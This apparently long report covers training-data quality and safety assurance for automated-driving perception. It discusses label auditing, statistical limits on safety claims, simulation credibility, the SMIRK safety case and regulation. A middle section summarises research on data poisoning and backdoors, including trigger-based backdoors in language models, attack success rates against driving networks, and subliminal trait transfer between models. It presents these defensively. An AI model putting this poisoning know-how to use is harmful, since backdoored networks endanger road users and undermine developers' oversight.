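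Developers sometimes plant known errors to measure how many a check catches. This can make the check look better than it is. Penquitt and colleagues found that methods which do well on artificial label errors struggle with real ones. Having people label a random sample without seeing the model's output is more informative. If they mark 300 pedestrians, chosen independently, and the automatic labels include every one, the developers can be 95% confident that the automatic labels miss fewer than about 1% of pedestrians. Those 300 may include no wheelchair users after dark, so developers have to audit that group separately, using examples found without the model's help, for instance by recording volunteers on a closed road.

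## How can training data be tampered with, and what limits the damage?

Data poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering training samples to change what a network learns. Accidental label errors are scattered across a dataset, but an attacker can concentrate errors where they do the most harm and leave the rest of the data intact.

NIST, the US standards institute, lists several kinds of poisoning in its 2023 taxonomy of attacks. Availability poisoning lowers overall performance, for example by mislabelling thousands of images of road signs. Targeted poisoning makes the network fail on particular inputs, such as the stop sign at one junction. Backdoor poisoning teaches the network to work normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular sticker, and then give the output the attacker chose.

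### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Availability poisoning lowers the test score, so developers will probably notice it. A backdoor hardly affects the score, because the test data do not contain the trigger. Suppose a detector finds 99% of ordinary stop signs but misses every sign with a certain sticker. If none of the 10,000 signs in the test set has the sticker, the detector scores 99%, just as it would without the backdoor. If two have it, the score is 98.98%.

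Developers cannot record examples of a trigger they do not know, the way they can record wheelchair users after dark, and there are far too many possible triggers to test them all.

### Where an attacker could get in

Developers of driving networks often start with weights learned from public data, which outsiders may be able to change. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large dataset for training language models. They also warn that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply training data, though researchers have studied this route less.

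Attackers can also tamper with the data that customer fleets collect, because anyone can put an object in front of a car's camera. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* that newly collected data are easier to reach than the original training set, which usually only an insider can access.

Developers can also inherit a fault from a supplier's pre-trained model. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its partners, warns that bad data can compromise the model trained on them and any later model built on that model. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends that developers "Know Your Supplier", and names transport safety as a use of data that policymakers should consider protecting.

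Generators and simulator assets deserve particular care because a single fault can spread to many samples. If a supplier's model of a van appears in 2% of 500,000 simulated images, someone who tampers with that one file alters 10,000 images. If the developers use the same simulator for their test data, the altered van appears there too. If it is also mislabelled there, the test counts the network's errors as correct.

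### How selection can favour planted samples

Active learning sends labellers the images that the network is most uncertain about, so an attacker can try to get planted images selected by making the network uncertain about them. Zhi and colleagues tested this on small pictures in ten classes. The altered images they planted made up 0.5% of the unlabelled pool, and the developers' budget covered labels for 10% of it. The planted images had correct labels, and the researchers considered the alterations too slight for people to notice.

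| How the developers chose images | Planted images chosen | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Smallest gap between the two likeliest classes | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Highest entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Lowest probability for the likeliest class | 95.8% | 48.2% |

Attack success is the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigned to the attacker's class. If an attacker planted 50 images in a pool of 10,000, choosing by entropy would put about 45 of them among the 1,000 labelled images, raising their share from 0.5% of the pool to 4.5% of the labelled set. Even when the researchers did not tune the planted images to look uncertain, choosing by entropy picked 29% of them.

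The attacker in these tests had full access to the developers' current network. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the planted images using a different network, the advantage over random selection disappeared, because the two networks were uncertain about different images. Keeping the weights secret should therefore help, although an attacker might extract them from a car. The researchers also suggest combining several selection rules or adding randomness, so an attacker cannot tune images to one fixed rule. They did not test selection for variety, but think it may be vulnerable too.

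### How many samples does an attacker need?

To test whether a large dataset dilutes the effect of poisoned documents, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and most of the larger ones also received more data. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

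The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned samples was also the main factor in the attack's success when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

These numbers do not transfer directly to a car's cameras. A trigger phrase is always the same text, whereas a camera records an object from different distances and angles and in different light. Perception networks also learn from labelled images, often going through the same images many times. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and did not establish whether backdoors from initial training would survive the later training that developers normally give a language model.

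Draganov, Dur and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a different attack on language models, which depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number. Developers of vision systems should therefore not assume that 250 poisoned samples are enough for an attacker, or that a large dataset will protect them.

### Backdoors in driving perception

Researchers have planted backdoors in most types of perception network that a car might use. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes attacks on networks that assign every pixel to a class. A printed pattern in view can make such a network relabel part of the scene, while its output on other scenes stays normal. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the arrangement of several objects as the trigger, so there is no single mark to look for. It reports success rates above 95%, including for attacks that hide a person from the detector.

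Some attacks also work in the physical world. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), a traffic cone caused a poisoned network to misread the lanes in four real driving scenes, despite changes in background and lighting. *MOBA* (2025) made objects shrink or disappear in lidar data, and the attack still worked on networks that combine lidar with a camera. A second sensor is therefore not a reliable defence if one poisoned network processes data from both.

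Physical attacks can be much less reliable than digital ones. *BadDet+* (2026) cites work showing that triggers added to images by software often carry over poorly to real objects such as traffic signs. In all these experiments the researchers themselves poisoned the networks, so the success rates give little indication of how easily an outsider could get samples into a carmaker's dataset.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

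Inspecting samples may not be enough when another model produced them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. The researchers instructed a teacher language model to love cats, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. A student model trained only on the remaining numbers still became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

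Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs that its training ignored. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to copy only those three outputs, on unrelated images such as random noise (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student then recognised more than 50% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

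A simplified calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Let Δ be a small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J describe how much each copied output changes with each weight. The student still has the original weights, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

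step = η × JᵀJΔ

The agreement between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · step = η × |JΔ|²

This is never negative, whatever the images show, so copying the teacher on noise tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights, including those that recognise digits. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs is no longer JΔ and the argument fails.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model (a method called LoRA), not when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on context. In one test, the student named wolves in 50% of answers when given the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 13% without it.

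*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect when training all the weights of a smaller model, and also between models with different starting weights, though it was usually much weaker there. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison model did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

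Scrambling the data does not reliably remove the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in the original experiments. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one drawn at the teacher's frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in one family of models.

The effect can also reach generated images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that expressed a love of cats. When the student then processed an image generator's text prompts, the generator produced cats more often. The result was similar when the teacher expressed hatred of them, so the student seems to have picked up the subject more than the attitude.

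None of these experiments involved a driving network. But transfer is strongest when both networks start from the same model, as they would if a company fine-tuned two networks from one pre-trained model and then trained one on the other's outputs. The company's records should therefore show which model produced each label or image, and which earlier model that model came from.

### Provenance records and signatures

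The NSA guidance recommends recording the data's origin and every later change in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. Developers also compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes. Whoever revises the data signs the new version, and augmented samples that developers keep get their own ledger entries.

These measures can reveal tampering after the first signature, but not before it. If someone stages a scene in front of a fleet car, the camera records it accurately and the signature is valid. A wrong label signed by a dishonest labeller also has a valid signature. The NSA also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data, but this doesn't cover compromised data that nobody has discovered yet.

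Records also help after an attack is discovered. If developers learn that a supplier's van model was compromised, they can use the records to find all 10,000 images that contain it, remove them and retrain. They should restart from weights that predate those images, because further training on clean data may remove a backdoor only slowly. In Souly and colleagues' tests, such training weakened some backdoors more than others.

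### Checking samples and labels

Outlier checks flag samples that look unlike the rest. Suppose a million images include 250 planted ones, and a check flags 80% of those and 1% of the others. It flags 200 planted images and about 10,000 genuine ones, and misses 50 planted images. People have to review every flagged image because many will be valuable rare scenes, and the reviewers may not recognise a subtle alteration.

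Duplicate checks catch an attacker who inserts the same image many times, but can miss copies that vary enough. Draganov and colleagues' attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including outlier checks and rewriting every sample, though audits of the trained model sometimes detected it.

Relabelling by a second team works against false labels if that team cannot see the first team's answers. Developers would have to recheck about 12,000 randomly chosen labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 false labels in a million. Relabelling does nothing against Zhi and colleagues' attack, because the planted images already had the right labels.

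### Training on separate partitions

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a defence with a mathematical guarantee. They divide the training data into separate parts, train one network on each and let the networks vote. A rule based only on a sample's own content decides which part it joins, so inserting or deleting one sample affects one network. At worst, that network switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. A decision therefore cannot change if

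number of inserted or deleted samples < (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2

If 70 of 100 networks vote for "stop" and 20 for "give way", the decision remains "stop" after any 24 insertions or deletions of training images. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it is equivalent to deleting one image and inserting another.

On German traffic signs, with 43 classes and about 1,000 images per class, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the predicted class of at least half of the test images would stay the same after 20 insertions or deletions in the training data. A version that assumes only the labels are false gave the same guarantee against 176 changed labels. For the remaining test images, the guarantees were weaker or absent.

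The method can leave many networks with no examples of a rare condition. If a dataset has 50 images of wheelchair users and developers divide it at random among 100 networks, about 60 networks will get none. The guarantee also applies only to the divided data. If all 100 networks start from the same compromised pre-trained model, they may all respond to its trigger. A faulty generator can also put samples into every part. Developers could keep each supplier's data in a single part, so that one bad supplier controls only one vote, but each network would then learn from a single source.

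### A test set held by others

If developers randomly split a poisoned dataset into training and test sets, some planted samples end up in the test set with the attacker's labels. A network with the backdoor matches those labels and is marked correct, which can slightly raise its score. A separate organisation can avoid this by collecting and labelling its own test data and withholding it from the developers and their suppliers.

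Such a test should reveal a general loss of performance, and a targeted failure if it includes the targeted inputs. It will miss a backdoor unless the test data happen to contain the trigger. Developers therefore also need to limit the harm when the network fails. For example, a car could compare the network's detections with a separately sourced map of stop signs, and slow down if the map shows a sign that the network has not found.

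## What can be claimed about safety from selected or synthetic data?

If a network does well on a test set that nobody has tampered with, developers know only that it did well on those images. To claim that a car is safe, they have to infer a failure rate on the road from this result.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in operation. If developers draw n independent tests from operation, the probability that the network passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, developers can rule out any p that would make this probability less than 5%. The limit is

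p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 tests, that is about 0.1%. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The limit applies only to the tested version of the network. If developers fix a failure and the new version passes the same 3,000 tests, they cannot claim the 0.1% limit for it, because they used those tests to improve the network.

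Deaths are so rare that this method needs enormous distances. US traffic kills roughly one person per 100 million miles. To show that a car is no worse than this, developers would need 300 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars nearly 14 years at an average of 25 mph, day and night. If the car were truly 20% safer, they would need more than 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing that it is safer at all.

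*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, estimated that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries, and concluded that the industry needs new ways to test them. Even if nobody had died in the 170 million miles behind Waymo's safety figures, the upper limit on the death rate, at 95% confidence, would be 1.8 per 100 million miles, and Waymo has changed its software repeatedly over that distance.

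Crashes of any kind are much more common than fatal ones, so estimating their rate takes less driving. In a mailing-list exchange about the RAND report, one engineer read from its graph that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, replied that the cars would have to encounter the same range of conditions, with the same frequency, as the human drivers they are compared with.

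Selected test data rarely meet this condition. Sahu and Carlan recommend test images that are likely to expose failures, and expect measured performance to drop as a result. Developers have to reweight such results before estimating a failure rate. Abrecht and colleagues point out that it is very difficult to draw a representative sample of anything as varied as road scenes, so even an attempt at random sampling may not meet the condition.

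A post on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything developers knew before the driving began. Suppose they are 90% sure that a car causes one death per 100 million miles, and think that otherwise it causes five. After 30 million miles without a death, they should be 97% sure. If they had started at 50%, they would reach only 77%. Evidence about the training data can justify a higher starting figure, but it has to be good because the conclusion depends heavily on it. The post accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

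### Counting independent tests

Developers often have far fewer independent tests than images. Suppose they film 1,000 stop signs in 30 frames each. If the results on two frames of the same sign have a correlation of ρ, the frames are worth about

effective number = total frames / (1 + (frames per sign − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 30,000 / 15.5, or about 1,935. If the network made no errors, the limit on its failure rate would be about 0.15%, not 0.01%. Filming each sign for longer could never raise the effective number above 2,000, so filming new signs would help much more.

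Developers cannot measure ρ if the network never fails, so the safest choice is to count each sign once, which gives a limit of 0.3%. Even the signs may not be independent. If the developers filmed all of them on five drives, each sign shares its weather, light and camera settings with about 200 others.

### Adding simulated tests

A developer can run millions of simulated tests, but they reveal the real failure rate only if the simulator fails where reality does. Each real failure occurs in a situation that the network either also fails in the simulator or passes there. It follows that

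real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which the network fails in reality but passes in the simulator

To estimate the last term, developers need matched tests, which run the same scenario in reality and in the simulator. If the network passes 3,000 simulated tests and 300 matched real tests, the simulated failure rate is below about 0.1%, and the rate of real failures that the simulator misses is below about 1%. Adding these gives a limit of about 1.1% on the real failure rate, which is slightly worse than the 1% limit from the 300 real tests alone.

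Developers can also be only 90% confident in the combined limit, because each of the two figures in the sum has a 5% chance of being wrong. Ten million simulated tests without a failure would lower the sum to about 1%, and developers would need more matched tests to get below that. Simulation is still useful for finding faults, since engineers can investigate a simulated failure even if they do not know how often it would happen on the road.

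### When simulation saves real tests

Simulation can make real tests go further if failures are fairly common and the simulator reproduces most of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for combining a few accurate measurements with many cheap predictions. They demonstrated it in fields such as astronomy and ecology, but a simulated test can serve as the prediction of a real one:

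estimated real rate = simulated rate + (real failures − simulated failures in the matched tests) / number of matched tests

For example, a network might fail 9.5% of 100,000 simulated tests. In 400 matched tests, it fails five only in reality and three only in the simulator. The correction is (5 − 3)/400, or 0.5 percentage points, so the estimated real failure rate is 10%.

The gain in precision comes from the small number of disagreements. Let r be 1 if the network fails a real test and 0 if it passes, and let s be the same for the simulated test. With n matched tests and N simulated ones,

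variance of the estimate = variance of (s − r) / n + variance of s / N

With a failure rate of 10%, the variance of r is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the matched tests disagree 2% of the time, equally often in each direction, the variance of s − r is only 0.02. With very many simulated tests, the last term is negligible, and 400 real tests do the work of

400 × 0.09 / 0.02 = 1,800

The margin of error falls from 2.9 percentage points to 1.4. With only 10,000 simulated tests, the 400 real ones would give the same margin of error as about 1,500 real tests alone.

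A poor simulator can make this estimate worse than one from the real tests alone. To prevent this, developers can multiply every simulated result by a weight λ, a technique called a control variate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the predictions are biased, and that with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as an estimate from the real data alone. The table shows how many real tests alone would give the same precision as 400 matched tests, assuming unlimited simulated tests and equal errors in both directions.

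| Real failure rate | Matched tests that disagree | Worth without a weight | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 10% | 360 | 500 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1,980 | 2,090 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 200 | 400 |

In the last row, reality and the simulator agree in 99.8% of tests, but the network never fails the same test in both. The best weight is therefore zero, and the simulator does not help estimate the failure rate. With a failure rate of 0.1%, developers would also have a 67% chance of seeing no real failure in 400 tests, in which case they could not tell whether the simulator reproduces failures. The method is much better for evaluating a detector that misses a few per cent of signs than for supporting a claim about fatal crashes.

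Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how accurate the predictions are. For the basic method, they assume that the matched and unmatched cases come from the same distribution, and that nobody used these data to build the predictor. For a car, both sets of scenarios must also represent the conditions the car will operate in. If developers run the 400 matched tests on a dry track, the correction they learn for the simulator may be wrong for spray from a lorry. They also need to finish adjusting the simulator before they run the matched tests.

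These conditions are hardest to meet for dangerous events, which developers cannot safely stage in reality. Developers can instead rebuild recorded drives in the simulator and run the network on both versions. This tests perception safely, but only in situations that a car has already recorded.

### What makes a simulator credible

Developers usually check the parts of a simulator before they compare complete simulated tests with real ones. They might compare the simulated car's braking distance with track measurements, and the simulated camera's noise with that of the real camera. But a simulator with accurate parts can still produce the wrong test result for a particular network, because the network may react to a difference between simulation and reality that nobody thought to measure.

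Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, describe four ways in which a synthetic image can match a real image of the same scenario:

- The pixel values are similar.
- The network's internal features are similar.
- The network's outputs are similar.
- The network makes the same safety-relevant errors.

A synthetic image may look real to an engineer and still make the network produce a different output than the real image would, because small differences in pixels can change the output. Judging the match by its effect on safety is less strict about unimportant details. For example, if a car is driving slowly and a simulator draws a pedestrian 200 metres away badly, it does not matter whether the network detects that pedestrian.

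The researchers chose 90 photographs from KITTI and made synthetic versions of each. They ran three detectors on both versions and counted the larger objects that a detector found in one version but not the other. They also tried different settings for contrast, brightness and sharpness. The table gives the number of inconsistent detections with the best and worst settings.

| Detector | Images in the style of CARLA | Images generated from outlines | Images generated from distances |
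|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

Even the best result left more than one inconsistent detection per image. The best settings also differed between detectors, so evidence that a simulator is credible for one network does not automatically apply to another. Developers should probably also repeat the matched tests after retraining.

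The benefit of adjusting the settings is less certain than Cheng and colleagues suggest. They tried 125 combinations on 90 images and reported the best result on those same images, so some of the improvement may be luck. They acknowledge that they have not tested the settings on new scenarios. Their count of disagreements also gives equal weight to objects the detector finds only in the real image and objects it misses there but finds in the synthetic one, although a safety claim depends mainly on the second kind.

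A bigger problem is that their formal definition accepts a synthetic image if at least one real image of the same scenario leads to the same safety-relevant result. Suppose a network detects a pedestrian in the synthetic image but in only one of 100 real images of the same scenario. The synthetic image meets the definition even though the network misses the pedestrian in the other 99. Developers therefore need to know how often the results agree, which matched tests can show.

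### The safety case for SMIRK

The safety case for SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, uses only synthetic data. Its main claim, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain. That domain is very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

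When the simulated radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, the object probably does not resemble the training data, so the system rejects it and does not brake. The developers added this check because they considered needless emergency braking harder for a driver to control than a missed pedestrian, since the driver can still brake for the pedestrian.

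The argument relies on 34 documents. Engineers who had not helped to develop the detector tested it on 208,884 images.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

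The developers' conclusion that the component met every requirement depends on which limit applies to the last measure. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the developers used a limit of 3%. The component meets only the 3% limit with the check, and produces too many false positives without it.

The averages also hide a high miss rate for one of the three figures in the verification data, a construction worker. The check added 2,762 missed pedestrians, all within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them were images of him. All three figures appeared in the same scenarios, so about 29,000 images should show him within 50 metres. His miss rate at that range was therefore about 9%, above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole. The developers checked the limits separately for children, but not for him. The training data contained no construction workers,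 so the check may have rejected him because of his clothes. Once the system rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in later frames.

The developers then tested the complete system in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians. It braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. These results do not estimate a failure rate, because the developers chose the scenarios to cover pairs of conditions. Even if the scenarios had been randomly sampled from operation, 25 successes would show only that the system fails to brake at the first opportunity less than about 11% of the time. The large number of images is also misleading, because they come from fewer than 2,000 scenarios and show only three people.

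SMIRK has no domain gap while it runs in the simulator that produced its data, but its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, and the only objects used to test for needless braking are simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The results therefore provide no evidence about how it responds to deer, bins or road signs. All the pedestrians also have the same radar signature.

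The developers expect most of the requirements to carry over to a real car, but think the parts of the safety case about data and deployment would change most. They recommend comparing the results with physical tests in controlled surroundings and trying other simulators, because different simulators have given considerably different results for similar scenarios. A version for real roads would also need recordings from the car's own camera that show many different people and objects.

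Some of the real-world tests would be manageable. If the system detected all 42 independently chosen pedestrians, developers could claim that it misses fewer than 7% of pedestrians. Needless braking would take much longer to test. To claim that it happens at most once in 100,000 miles, they would need about 300,000 miles without a case.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and monitoring after release

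A check like SMIRK's can support a claim about the data by rejecting inputs that the data did not cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews such methods and explains why an input may be a problem. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may have too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the data contain, perhaps because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A check that compares inputs with the training data may flag the first two signs as unfamiliar, but the comparison gives no grounds for rejecting the third, because the data contain it.

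Suppose a million images include 10,000 unfamiliar ones. The network fails on 20% of these and on 0.1% of the rest, which makes 2,990 failures. A check rejects 90% of the unfamiliar images and 1% of the others. If it rejects failures at the same rate as other images within each group, about 1,180 failures remain. Sahu and Carlan suggest measuring the remaining risk by the failures that get past such a check. Developers can look for these failures by labelling a random sample of the accepted images.

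The check also rejects 18,900 images, more than half of them familiar, and the car needs a safe response to each one. SMIRK responds by not braking, which is reasonable only if an attentive driver can take over. A driverless car would need to do something else, such as slow down or rely on another sensor. Developers should therefore count wrongly rejected pedestrians as misses, as SMIRK's developers did.

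How well the autoencoder works as a check also depends on how much of the image it is given. When SMIRK's developers gave it the whole image, it responded to large changes such as nightfall but could not distinguish the simple shapes from pedestrians. It did better when they gave it only the area around the detected object. It was still unreliable for objects within 10 metres of the car, so they switched it off at that range.

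Checking images one at a time will not reveal every change in operating conditions. Each foggy image may look familiar even if fog has become three times as common. If a network makes errors on 20% of foggy images and 2% of others, this change could raise its overall error rate from about 2.2% to 2.5%. Developers can detect the increase only by recording how often each condition occurs and updating their estimate of the error rate.

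Abrecht and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 requires developers to monitor vehicles in the field to check their earlier risk estimates and identify new risks. Hodge and colleagues argue that a safety case must include evidence that the system will remain safe throughout its service life. If monitoring reveals a problem and developers retrain the network, they have to test the new version.

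## What do regulators require of training data and simulated evidence?

In Europe, an aircraft maker must satisfy the EU's aviation regulator before an aircraft enters service. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government steps in later if it finds a defect. The table compares the main rules and guidance as they stood in late 2026.

| Rules or guidance | Training data | Synthetic data as evidence | Who checks |
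|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation guidance | Complete, representative, independent of the test data | Supplements real tests | The EU aviation regulator |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Coverage rules concern test scenarios | Virtual tests count if the simulator is credible | National approval authorities |
| US medical-device guidance | Represents the intended patients, independent of the test data | No general rule | The US regulator, before sale for most AI devices |
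| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Relevant, sufficiently representative, as complete and free of errors as possible | No general rule | The provider or an outside body, depending on the product |

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper, last revised in 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Developers first write quality requirements for their training, validation and test data. According to Stefani and colleagues, these must include completeness, representativeness and a traceable origin. Developers also prescribe a distribution for the operating conditions and show that they sampled the data accordingly. EASA expects them to sample the datasets independently of each other and to confirm that the test data cover the whole operational design domain with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".

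EASA does not put a number on that level or specify how to measure it. It suggests statistical tests for comparing the data with the prescribed distribution, but Stefani and colleagues report that in an early trial with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, these tests could reject data that visibly matched the target. The trial compared the lengths of different flight phases with bell-shaped target distributions, for a network that predicts a component's remaining useful life. Changing the significance level changed whether the data passed, but developers would then have to justify the new level.

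EASA also commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to find out whether existing methods could meet its objectives. The project's final report, published in 2024, found useful methods but none that worked for every application. Methods that suit a few numerical parameters do not extend easily to images or speech, so developers have to combine several and justify their choice. Developers can therefore meet the objectives in part, but those building a camera-based landing system have far fewer suitable methods than those whose network receives only altitude and speed.

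In November 2025 EASA published a rule-making proposal, NPA 2025-07, which would turn much of this guidance into detailed specifications. EASA accepted comments until February 2026. In August 2026 Stefani and colleagues still described EASA's methods of compliance as "anticipated", so developers cannot yet treat them as settled requirements.

Laux and colleagues reported in 2022 that EASA's early position was that developers should never use synthetic data, however realistic, without analysing and reducing their biases. Synthetic tests supplement tests on real data but do not replace them, because without tests on real data the assurances about what the network has learned would not apply. EASA also accepted that synthetic data help find cases that are very rare, costly or difficult to reproduce.

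This position suits a network that uses camera images, since developers can usually film more runways. It is harder to apply to a collision-avoidance network, because nobody can record near mid-air collisions in large numbers. But such a network may take only a few numbers as input, such as height and bearing, so a simulation can be wrong in far fewer ways.

### Road vehicles

The UN body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, was not yet in force in late 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) said it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It would then take effect at the end of January 2027,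 except in countries that have objected or chosen to wait.

The US belongs to a different treaty, for which the same UN body prepared a parallel text. Under that treaty, a country considers adopting all or part of a regulation through its own law, and can give notice that it is unable to adopt it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A UN vote therefore does not change what a manufacturer has to prove in the US.

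Both texts apply to driverless cars and to systems that let the driver stop watching the road. They rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

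The regulation's provisions on coverage concern the tests. According to the paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the manufacturer must explain how it chose scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state its method, metrics and targets. Assessors then judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, also claims that "miles driven is not evidence". This goes further than the quoted paragraphs, which count road tests towards coverage.

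None of the quoted paragraphs sets a requirement for training data. A manufacturer could therefore comply with them using a network trained on a poor dataset, provided the tests were good enough to reveal the resulting weaknesses. The tests may not be good enough to reveal weaknesses in rare conditions.

Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). The EU already had criteria for judging virtual tests in its type-approval rules for automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex. A UN regulation on driver assistance, also on EUR-Lex, has an appendix on the same subject. Both frameworks cover

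- what the simulator can do,
- how closely its results match measurements,
- whether its data and algorithms are sound,
- whether the people who use it have the right training and experience, and
- whether it suits the operating conditions and the purpose of the test.

The manufacturer chooses how to measure a simulation's match with reality and must justify the accuracy it requires. It could therefore compare a simulated camera's brightness and noise with the real camera's, rather than use the more demanding test of comparing a detector's results on matched real and simulated images.

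Foretellix's *Virtual Testing Gains Regulatory Ground* describes a proposal under which manufacturers would have to carry out at least 30% of the required tests for automatic emergency braking physically, with at least one for each relevant variant of a scenario. The proposal would limit how much a manufacturer can rely on simulation, but it does not specify how accurate the simulation has to be.

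In the EU, approval authorities or their technical services assess the evidence, under rules restated in a 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex. They can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 that would allow these tests to be virtual, if they stay within what the simulator can do. If the assessors use the manufacturer's simulator, they may repeat its errors.

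### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but it describes what reviewers expect in an application. The draft recommends that companies describe how they collected and labelled their data, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how they kept development and test data apart.

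In principles issued in 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators advise developers to consider every source of dependence between training and test data, including shared patients, shared hospitals and the way staff acquired the data. Suppose one hospital scans most of its cancer patients on a particular machine. A network could learn to associate that machine's noise with cancer and would still do well on new patients from the same hospital, so scans from a different hospital would be a better test.

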